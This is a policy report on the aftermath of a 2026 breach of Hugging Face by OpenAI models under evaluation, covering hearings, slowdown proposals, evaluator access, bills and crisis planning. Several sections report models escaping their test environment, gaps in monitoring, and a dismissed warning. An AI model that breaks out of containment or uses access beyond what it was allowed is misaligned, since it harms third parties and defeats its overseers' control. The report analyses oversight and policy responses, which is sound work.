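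Hawley, a Republican, called OpenAI's conduct "reckless" and opened an investigation. He objected to the redactions in OpenAI's report and to the outside investigators' limited access, and asked who would be liable "when AI goes rogue" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). He gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions (Solender and Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). Van Hollen, a Democrat, wanted federal cybersecurity agencies to have immediate access to information about the risks of OpenAI's models.

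Congress had a poor record of turning such concern into law. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that in 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI and its safeguards, but Congress did little in response.

### Proposals to slow down

Senator Bernie Sanders made the most drastic proposal when he announced a bill that would ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had written safety rules. In an essay of 12 September, Amodei instead proposed "pacing", or continuing to develop AI at a limited speed so that safety work can keep up. He warned that without pacing, rogue agents might take over the entire internet, perhaps within six months.

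ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the plan. Each leading lab would first give independent evaluators lasting access similar to its employees', with desks, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else. The labs would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from democratic governments. Anthropic wanted an exemption from competition law because rivals that jointly restrict output may be breaking it.

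Amodei also wanted agreements with authoritarian governments, and ranked them by difficulty:

1. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons.
2. A harder one would have both sides test models for dangerous abilities before release, perhaps through a global standards body.
3. The hardest would be a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.

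He compared the last to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent.

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the general direction within hours. Musk had stayed out of the industry's earlier joint appeals that year. Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

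The companies favoured joint action because they faced a prisoner's dilemma. Each might prefer a slower race to a reckless one, but a lab that slows down alone loses customers and staff to rivals that do not. This explains why Amodei asked for an agreement and for government help, but a company that wanted rules to burden smaller competitors would ask for the same things. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down by themselves, and said that otherwise their appeal was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules written to suit the companies they govern.

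Competition with China limits how much time the plan can buy. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead, because a longer delay would put Chinese projects ahead. If American labs could reach some dangerous capability in 12 months and Chinese labs in 16, the Americans could take up to four extra months. A lead of that size is realistic, since DeepSeek needed about four months to match OpenAI's o1, but it leaves little time to solve problems that alignment researchers have worked on for years.

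Trump turned the proposal down the next day. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters in Ireland, and he blamed "negative forces" for warnings about things he said would not happen. He accepted the need for some regulation without giving details, and thought that winning would help with the risks (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He had dismissed fears of human extinction earlier that week (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). On 14 September he complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, according to WPLG's *The Latest* (2026).

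### The argument about China at the hearing

At the end of the month, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. It sought a court order, rather than damages, to bar OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". Altman declined an invitation to the Senate hearing that Hawley chaired the next day.

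Most of the witnesses wanted stricter oversight. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, called the recent incidents "our warning shots". He recommended independent evaluation throughout a model's development and said labs could have fully automated AI researchers within two years. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to consider strict liability when agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm even if nobody can prove it was careless. Hawley expressed the same idea as "if you break it, you pay for it."

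The senators disagreed about whether restraint was too risky for the United States. Joni Ernst, a Republican, wanted stronger safeguards but continued development. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," she said. Gary Peters, a Democrat, also worried that the country would fall behind if it slowed down alone. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that China, which tightly restricts the internet and social media, would let AI agents operate unchecked in its economy.

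Ernst and Gallego could both be right, because the Chinese government could keep agents under strict control at home while its companies built more capable models as fast as they could. China has combined censorship with rapid technical progress before. Gallego's argument is a good reason to expect Chinese interest in containment, monitoring and warnings about accidents, but a weaker reason to expect a speed limit, which Amodei thought was the hardest agreement to get. Ernst's argument applies to a pause but hardly at all to inspections or liability, which need not delay a careful company much.

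### One breach, three policies

The breach showed that OpenAI's models would do things their makers did not want, and were very good at doing them. People who stress the unwanted behaviour tend to want restraint. An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that models had broken out of their environments before and that nobody could fix every weakness a creative AI might find. Anthropic had disclosed a similar escape in April. If containment gets harder as models improve, slower development gives defenders time.

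Others saw an ordinary security failure. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had worked for OpenAI as a contractor, pointed out that the test environment was never sealed because it had a connection for downloading software. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect their critical systems from the internet. Booth's source at OpenAI said the company closely monitored agents on its coding platform but not, by default, models under evaluation. These problems have known remedies, and OpenAI accepted that its new controls would slow its research.

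The models' skill is an argument for faster AI development. If an American lab's agents can carry out such a breach by accident, a hostile government could do it on purpose, and the United States would want better models of its own first. OpenAI itself argued that security teams need highly capable models to find weaknesses before attackers do. Some people may reason the same way, since Jungherr and colleagues found that those who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more favourable to its military use.

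The breach also added to the dispute over who should control AI. Hugging Face had used its own open models to investigate the attack, and its head, Clem Delangue, concluded that no company could make AI safe in secret. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg fear that a few gatekeepers will control AI, while Amodei's side fears that dangerous abilities will spread faster than anyone can contain them. As with DeepSeek, each side could cite the breach in support of a position it already held.

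The known facts of this incident best support tighter security, because staff had a warning and let the test run. They don't show that tighter security would be enough for later models, which may be harder to contain even with good monitoring. They give the least support to racing, since hurried developers have less time to investigate an alert.

### Did the breach change public opinion?

No available poll isolates the effect of the breach, and opinion of AI was already worsening before it. In March 2026, 55 per cent of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll expected AI to do more harm than good in people's daily lives, up about 11 points since April 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them, Poll Finds* (2026). At that pace, the share would have reached about 61 per cent by September without the breach.

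Other repeated survey questions have the same problem. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that the share of Americans who felt angry about AI rose from 19 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent in August 2026. The second survey came after the disclosure, but also nearly two years after the first. Gallup and Bentley University found that the share who thought AI did more harm than good had grown from 31 per cent to nearly 40 per cent in a year, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, based on a survey from late June, shows that concern was already rising before the breach.

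The Annenberg Public Policy Center's second survey on AI is the best baseline for measuring how opinion changed after OpenAI's disclosure, because it ended two days earlier, on 19 July. A third survey with the same questions would show how far opinion moved, but that change would also include the effects of Coxon's resignation, the executives' appeal and an election campaign.

The breach produced no rally effect for Trump. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67 per cent of adults disapproved of his handling of AI in September. Without an earlier figure, we can't tell whether his approval on the issue had fallen, but there was no foreign attacker for the public to unite against.

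### What had changed by early December

Federal agencies acted under existing laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began an inquiry in the summer of 2026. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, CBS News (2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

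The companies partly kept their promises on evaluators. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff would have employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) set out agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other groups. Each group works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

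There is less evidence that anyone slowed down. OpenAI delayed the release of one model after the breach, according to Solender and Curi, but both OpenAI and Anthropic launched new flagship models in November. Spending on data centres also kept growing fast, though companies had planned much of it before July.

The labs also disagreed about how to measure speed. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with proof of adequate safeguards at each step. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that their suggested yardstick was perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

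perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words or word fragments in a text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the one that came next. A model that always gave the right word a one-in-eight chance would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would score lower. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected it to push labs towards reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. Until the labs agree on a measure, they can't check whether a rival is keeping to a limit.

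Washington and Beijing moved slightly further than Trump had predicted. On the day of his September summit with Xi Jinping, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The United States then announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. After another meeting in Shenzhen in November, Trump said the two sides had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, and the Chinese account called for AI to stay "always under human control". Neither account defined any guardrails. This modestly supports Gallego's view of Beijing, but it does not support the idea that Beijing would accept a limit on how fast AI is developed.

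By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer (2026) compares in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
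| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Companies need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a draft with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for unintended harm to third parties, and power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

The burden of the breach and its aftermath fell on a few companies. Hugging Face had to investigate and repair its systems, and OpenAI slowed its research somewhat and gave up a share sale in 2026. Taxpayers paid almost nothing, and no one asked the public to sacrifice anything.

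### The autumn cyberattacks

While politicians argued about rogue agents, people used AI in far more attacks. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is at least eight times the earlier rate, although AI was not necessarily behind every case. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, Newsweek reported.

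Officials mostly treated these attacks as a security problem. The British agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos had told the Senate much the same in September. He described an AI-assisted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, which failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. He wanted better information sharing and a clearer federal contact for operators under attack, and warned that many small American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks.

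That approach makes sense for most of the attacks. People chose the targets, so these were not cases of loss of control, and slower development at OpenAI or Anthropic would not have taken away tools that attackers already had. But a government that only tells utilities to change their passwords does not address how attackers get AI tools, which is a question for AI policy. According to the British agency, attackers relied on cheap open models and on illegally resold access to other models. Companies can cut off the resellers, but nobody can recall an open model after its release, which is the danger that Amodei's side emphasises.

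### A missed trigger, or too soon to judge?

*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the outside investigators within days of their report, calls the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Conditions for action were unusually good. Companies were asking for regulation, senators of both parties were angry, most voters wanted stricter rules, and draft laws existed. If these were not enough to produce a law, it is hard to see what would be, short of serious harm. Other shocks brought decisions much sooner. The Patriot Act became law 45 days after September 11, and Finland's parliament voted to join NATO within 12 weeks of the invasion of Ukraine.

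Delay may also matter more for AI than it did for oil spills or satellites. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. Even if it passed into law in March 2027, they would not start until September 2028. Hobbhahn thinks labs could have fully automated AI researchers by then.

Washington's response looks better when compared with the response to Sputnik. By 5 December, 137 days had passed since OpenAI's disclosure. At the same point after Sputnik, in mid-February 1958, Eisenhower had accepted extra defence spending, set up ARPA and proposed the education act, but he had not yet proposed NASA, and Congress did not pass the education act until late August. The Oil Pollution Act took 17 months. The breach was also a small shock by these standards, since it killed no one and most people never noticed any effect. For a shock of that size, getting inspectors into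 two leading labs and opening a channel to Beijing in less than five months is a substantial result.

But Eisenhower supported the main laws that followed Sputnik, whereas Trump opposed a slowdown from the start. Trump's remark in November about joint guardrails suggests he might accept some limits if China does too. The more immediate obstacle now is that this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it has not passed expires then, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again.

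## Plans made in advance for an AI crisis

Many people who work on AI policy expect a disaster or a frightening breakthrough to make their proposals possible. They have some reason to, since much of the Patriot Act came from drafts officials had written years earlier. In September 2026 the House intelligence committee warned that a "failure of imagination" about AI could lead to a disaster like September 11, according to International Business Times' *Not Taking AI Seriously Could Lead To a Catastrophe* (2026). Some researchers and officials have already written plans for what governments should do, some of which would slow AI development and others speed it up.

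### Lessons from three earlier crises

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that binding international rules on AI are close to impossible at present. The United States does not want to constrain its own industry. China, they think, cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A crisis could change this by making inaction worse than cooperation. Wilkinson and colleagues compare three past crises to see which conditions helped.

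| Crisis | What happened | Response | Lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Banks failed and credit froze in all the major economies | Central banks and finance ministries rescued banks, and governments later made banks hold more capital | Governments cooperate when all the major powers suffer, experts understand the cause, and capable institutions already exist |
| WannaCry ransomware, May 2017 | It infected over 200,000 computers in 100 countries in a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million | Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally | Technical experts can lead on a narrow problem, but no international body had the authority to act |
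| COVID-19 | Over 7 million people died by official counts, and perhaps 19 to 36 million in reality | Countries mostly acted alone, and the later Pandemic Agreement left key commitments non-binding or out altogether | Cooperation fails when people dispute the cause, distrust experts and can blame someone else |

Three cases can't establish which condition mattered most. The financial crisis met every condition, and COVID-19 also hurt every major power, so shared harm is not enough. The causes of the financial crisis also look clearer now than they did in 2008, when banks did not know which of their trading partners were insolvent. The rescues came quickly, but Congress did not pass the Dodd-Frank Act, its main banking reform, until 22 months after Lehman Brothers collapsed.

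The Chernobyl accident, which Wilkinson and colleagues mention only briefly, better supports their case for preparation. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Five months later, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted treaties on reporting nuclear accidents and helping the countries affected. The agency had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in the two years before the accident, so negotiators had texts to start from.

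### Treaty texts, triggers and checklists

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare "off-the-shelf" treaties for AI. Negotiators would settle the scope, main duties and wording in advance and postpone the hardest questions, such as enforcement and who pays. They would write the text in modules, so that governments could, for example, adopt a part on AI-designed pathogens without one on autonomous weapons. Agreed red lines would define unacceptable risks, and crossing one would activate a protocol, such as one for reporting a threat.

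Their example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which reduces the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. American officials had a draft ready years before enough countries supported it. That shows the value of a draft, but no sudden disaster produced the agreement. Postponing enforcement would also leave Washington and Beijing to settle their widest disagreement during an emergency. A partial text would still save time, and negotiating it would show each government what the other might accept.

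AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would get formal duties in a crisis. Governments would also create emergency powers, triggered by specified conditions, to demand data from companies or temporarily restrict how an AI system operates. Banking has a similar system, in which banks above a certain score automatically face closer supervision and must hold extra capital. AI is harder to score because the leading labs still can't agree on how to measure their models' progress, let alone how dangerous the models are.

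According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, a Chinese standards committee issued a guide to emergencies involving generative AI services.

Chorev and Predd treat preparing for an AI crisis as a matter of national security planning. Events abroad have repeatedly disrupted US presidents' strategies. The Arab revolutions drew Barack Obama back into the Middle East, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended Joe Biden's hope of a "stable and predictable" relationship with Moscow. Policymakers had seen many of the underlying trends but had not planned for their most difficult consequences. Chorev and Predd want Washington to prepare for a geopolitical crisis driven by AI, whatever officials expect of the technology, by reducing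 risks and making the country more competitive. Few people would object to this advice, partly because it does not say which goal should take priority when the two conflict.

A memo written for an AI policy event in early 2026 applies the same idea to campaign groups and think tanks. Each would list specific tasks for the one to three crises it considers most likely, update the list twice a year, and be ready to start at once. Staff would also use the list to identify what they lack, such as contacts among congressional aides. The author expects most groups to guess the wrong crisis but still do better than groups with no plan, because officials in an emergency fall back on what they already know. For example, Ben Bernanke, who ran the US central bank in 2008, had spent years studying the Great Depression. The author also warns that a group that declares an emergency too early could damage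 everyone else's credibility. Some readers said this kind of planning had helped them respond to the Hugging Face breach.

### The case against waiting for a wake-up call

In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, the policy writer Anton Leicht says he thinks people who count on a shock have thought too little about what it would be like. If safeguards stop most small-scale misuse, the first attack to succeed may come from a determined group and do enormous harm. Job losses may build up so gradually that no single month looks like a crisis. Near-misses, such as a supplier refusing an AI agent's order for a pathogen at the last moment, seldom reach the national news.

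Aviation shows how the lesson of a near-miss can be lost and how to prevent that. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after the same misunderstanding. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. In 1976 the US government started a confidential system, run by NASA, for reporting near-misses and similar incidents. It lets regulators and airlines learn from events the public never hears about.

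Some near-misses also change policy because leaders experience the danger themselves. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 led within a year to a hotline between Washington and Moscow and a partial ban on nuclear tests. The Hugging Face breach prompted several bills, but none had become law by early December. Near-misses can get attention, but Leicht is right to doubt that they are enough to get laws passed.

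A second problem is that AI's part in a disaster may become known too late. An AI-assisted cyberattack can look like the work of very skilled people, and officials may respond with better firewalls rather than rules for AI. In a pandemic, the disease would spread much faster than information about its origin. Leicht points out that serious discussion of whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory began only after it had killed millions. Similarly, Britain and the United States formally blamed North Korea for the WannaCry attack only seven months later, when Britain's reforms were already under way.

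AI companies can sometimes find out faster, because they keep records of how people use their models. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed hackers using its Claude model against about 30 organisations. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and published its findings within two months. OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face breach five days after Hugging Face announced it. But no company has such records when attackers run an open model on their own computers, as many seem to have done in autumn 2026. Leicht proposes investing more in tracing AI's role in crimes and disasters, which would help most in those cases. In the meantime, better firewalls are useful whether a person or an AI wrote the attack.

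Leicht also fears that the first shock will draw attention to the wrong problem. A faked video of a senior official might cause a stock market panic, and politicians would then regulate fake videos. After mass lay-offs, they would consult unions and employers rather than people who study loss of control. A later, more relevant shock would have less effect, because parties would already have taken positions and passed laws. He compares this to the Maginot Line, which France built in response to German aggression and which German forces bypassed in 1940.

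The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the French parliament approved the main funding in January 1930, three years before Hitler took power. Later shocks can also have larger effects than the first. Germany committed far more to defence in 2025, after Trump's quarrel with Ukraine's president, than it had in 2022. DeepSeek made Americans think about competition with China, but a serious debate about slowing down still took place 18 months later. Still, first reactions can last. Trump rejected a slowdown in 2026, citing competition with China.

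Leicht suggests that safety groups guard against the wrong first shock by allying themselves with unions and others who worry about AI for different reasons, but these allies would want their own demands in any law. His argument is strongest against groups that put off work until a crisis comes or prepare for only one kind of crisis, and does not count against measures that would help in almost any AI crisis, such as incident reporting and officials who understand the models.

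### Restraint or a national project

The best-known plan for mobilisation is the first recommendation in the *2024 Report to Congress* by the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. It calls on Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI and to let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defense secretary would also give the AI industry's supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority under rules based on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Suppliers have to fill DX-rated orders before all others, so other customers might wait longer for chips or electrical equipment. The recommendation includes no safety conditions. All 12 commissioners approved the report.

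Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, wants almost the opposite. His "Plan A", described in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, is a verified agreement between the United States and China. It would prohibit very rapid progress driven by AI systems that do AI research, so that superintelligence would arrive around 2040 instead of within a few years. It would also require developers to be open about their research.

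| | Plan A | Manhattan Project-style programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to agree | The United States and China | Congress and the president |
| What has to be ready | Ways to check that neither side is cheating | Contracts and powers, some of which exist |
| Most helpful shock | An accident that frightens both governments | A Chinese breakthrough or attack |
| Main risk | Secret research by one side | Less time for safety, and a faster Chinese effort in reply |

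The programme would be easier to start because one government could start it alone. After an attack of uncertain origin, a president could order more computing power within days, while inspectors might need months to agree on what to inspect. People who favour restraint therefore have more to gain from preparing in advance, especially by developing verification methods, many of which do not yet exist at scale.

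Two years on, Congress has not created the programme. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department project that he compared to the Manhattan Project, but it is meant to use AI and government data for scientific research. The next month Congress told the Pentagon to set up a committee to study AGI and other advanced AI. None of the ten chapters in USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) is about an American AGI programme. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) lists AI, chips and data security as the report's main concerns.

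Private spending made the proposal look less necessary. The original Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta planned to spend a combined $35 billion or so every two and a half weeks in 2026. A state programme could still offer what money alone could not, such as tighter secrecy and priority over other buyers. But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that China would notice such a project and might sabotage it.

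The Manhattan Project also shows how hard it can be to stop a mobilisation. Its scientists began work because they feared a German atomic bomb. By the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found strong evidence that Germany was nowhere near having one, yet the work continued. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project because Germany was not close to a bomb.

### Guarding against exaggeration and misuse

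People who have plans for a crisis have an incentive to believe that one is happening. An article in Current Affairs says that Dario Amodei has a financial interest in making dramatic predictions, because Anthropic becomes more valuable if people believe its products will shape the future. Campaigners for a pause gain members from frightening incidents, and defence companies gain contracts from reports of Chinese progress. These incentives don't make the warnings false, and the article acknowledges that Amodei may be right. But exaggerated claims about Soviet missiles after Sputnik and about Iraq after September 11 helped to justify expensive mistakes, so someone without a stake in the answer needs to check whether such warnings are accurate.

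Governments can also misuse the powers they gain. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift limits on the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. An official who could order any AI system to shut down in an emergency would have a much stronger threat against an uncooperative company. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want courts to limit emergency powers, and governments to use them openly and under scrutiny. Fixed trigger conditions would also make it harder for a government to invent an emergency, but a threshold can be set too high. The Hugging Face breach, for example, fell far below the level at which California and New York require companies to report an incident.

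Their list does not include expiry dates, which other reformers favour. Ordinary expiry dates offer weak protection, and Congress made most of the Patriot Act's temporary powers permanent. In 2004 the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed making emergency powers harder to extend each time. Congress would have to renew them every two months, first by a simple majority and then by 60, 70 and finally 80 per cent. When the House approved the Patriot Act's renewal in December 2005, the vote was 251 to 174, or 59 per cent, just short of what Ackerman's plan would require for a second renewal.

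Ackerman was writing about terrorism, where the aim is to return to normal once the danger has passed. The danger from AI could grow as models improve, and under Ackerman's rule a fifth of either chamber could end a restriction that was still needed. The rule would work better for powers such as emergency shutdowns and data seizures. Congress could put routine inspections in an ordinary law with no expiry date.

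Independent inquiries are the other main safeguard. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) proposes a bipartisan commission of members of Congress, former officials, outside experts, companies and public interest groups, with a first report due in six months. It would consider what government should do, who is responsible for AI harms, how to share information about risks, and which agreements to seek abroad, including with China. Baird would require safety reviews and independent evaluators inside companies without waiting for the report. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* instead proposes a committee drawn from both houses of Congress. This would keep AI companies from judging their own industry, but it would also exclude independent experts.

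Baird's main precedent is the work that followed September 11. The Markle Foundation, which she then led, convened a task force in April 2002. Within six months, the task force produced a plan for sharing intelligence. The official 9/11 Commission took much longer, partly because Bush at first opposed it. In July 2004, 16 months after the United States invaded Iraq, it reported finding no "collaborative operational relationship" between Iraq and al-Qaeda.

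Air accident investigators work much faster. The US National Transportation Safety Board can send a team within hours and compel companies to hand over evidence, and it usually publishes a preliminary report in about a month. OpenAI did not ask its outside investigators to examine the warning that its staff dismissed before the Hugging Face breach. A permanent board for AI accidents with its own legal powers could have looked into that warning.
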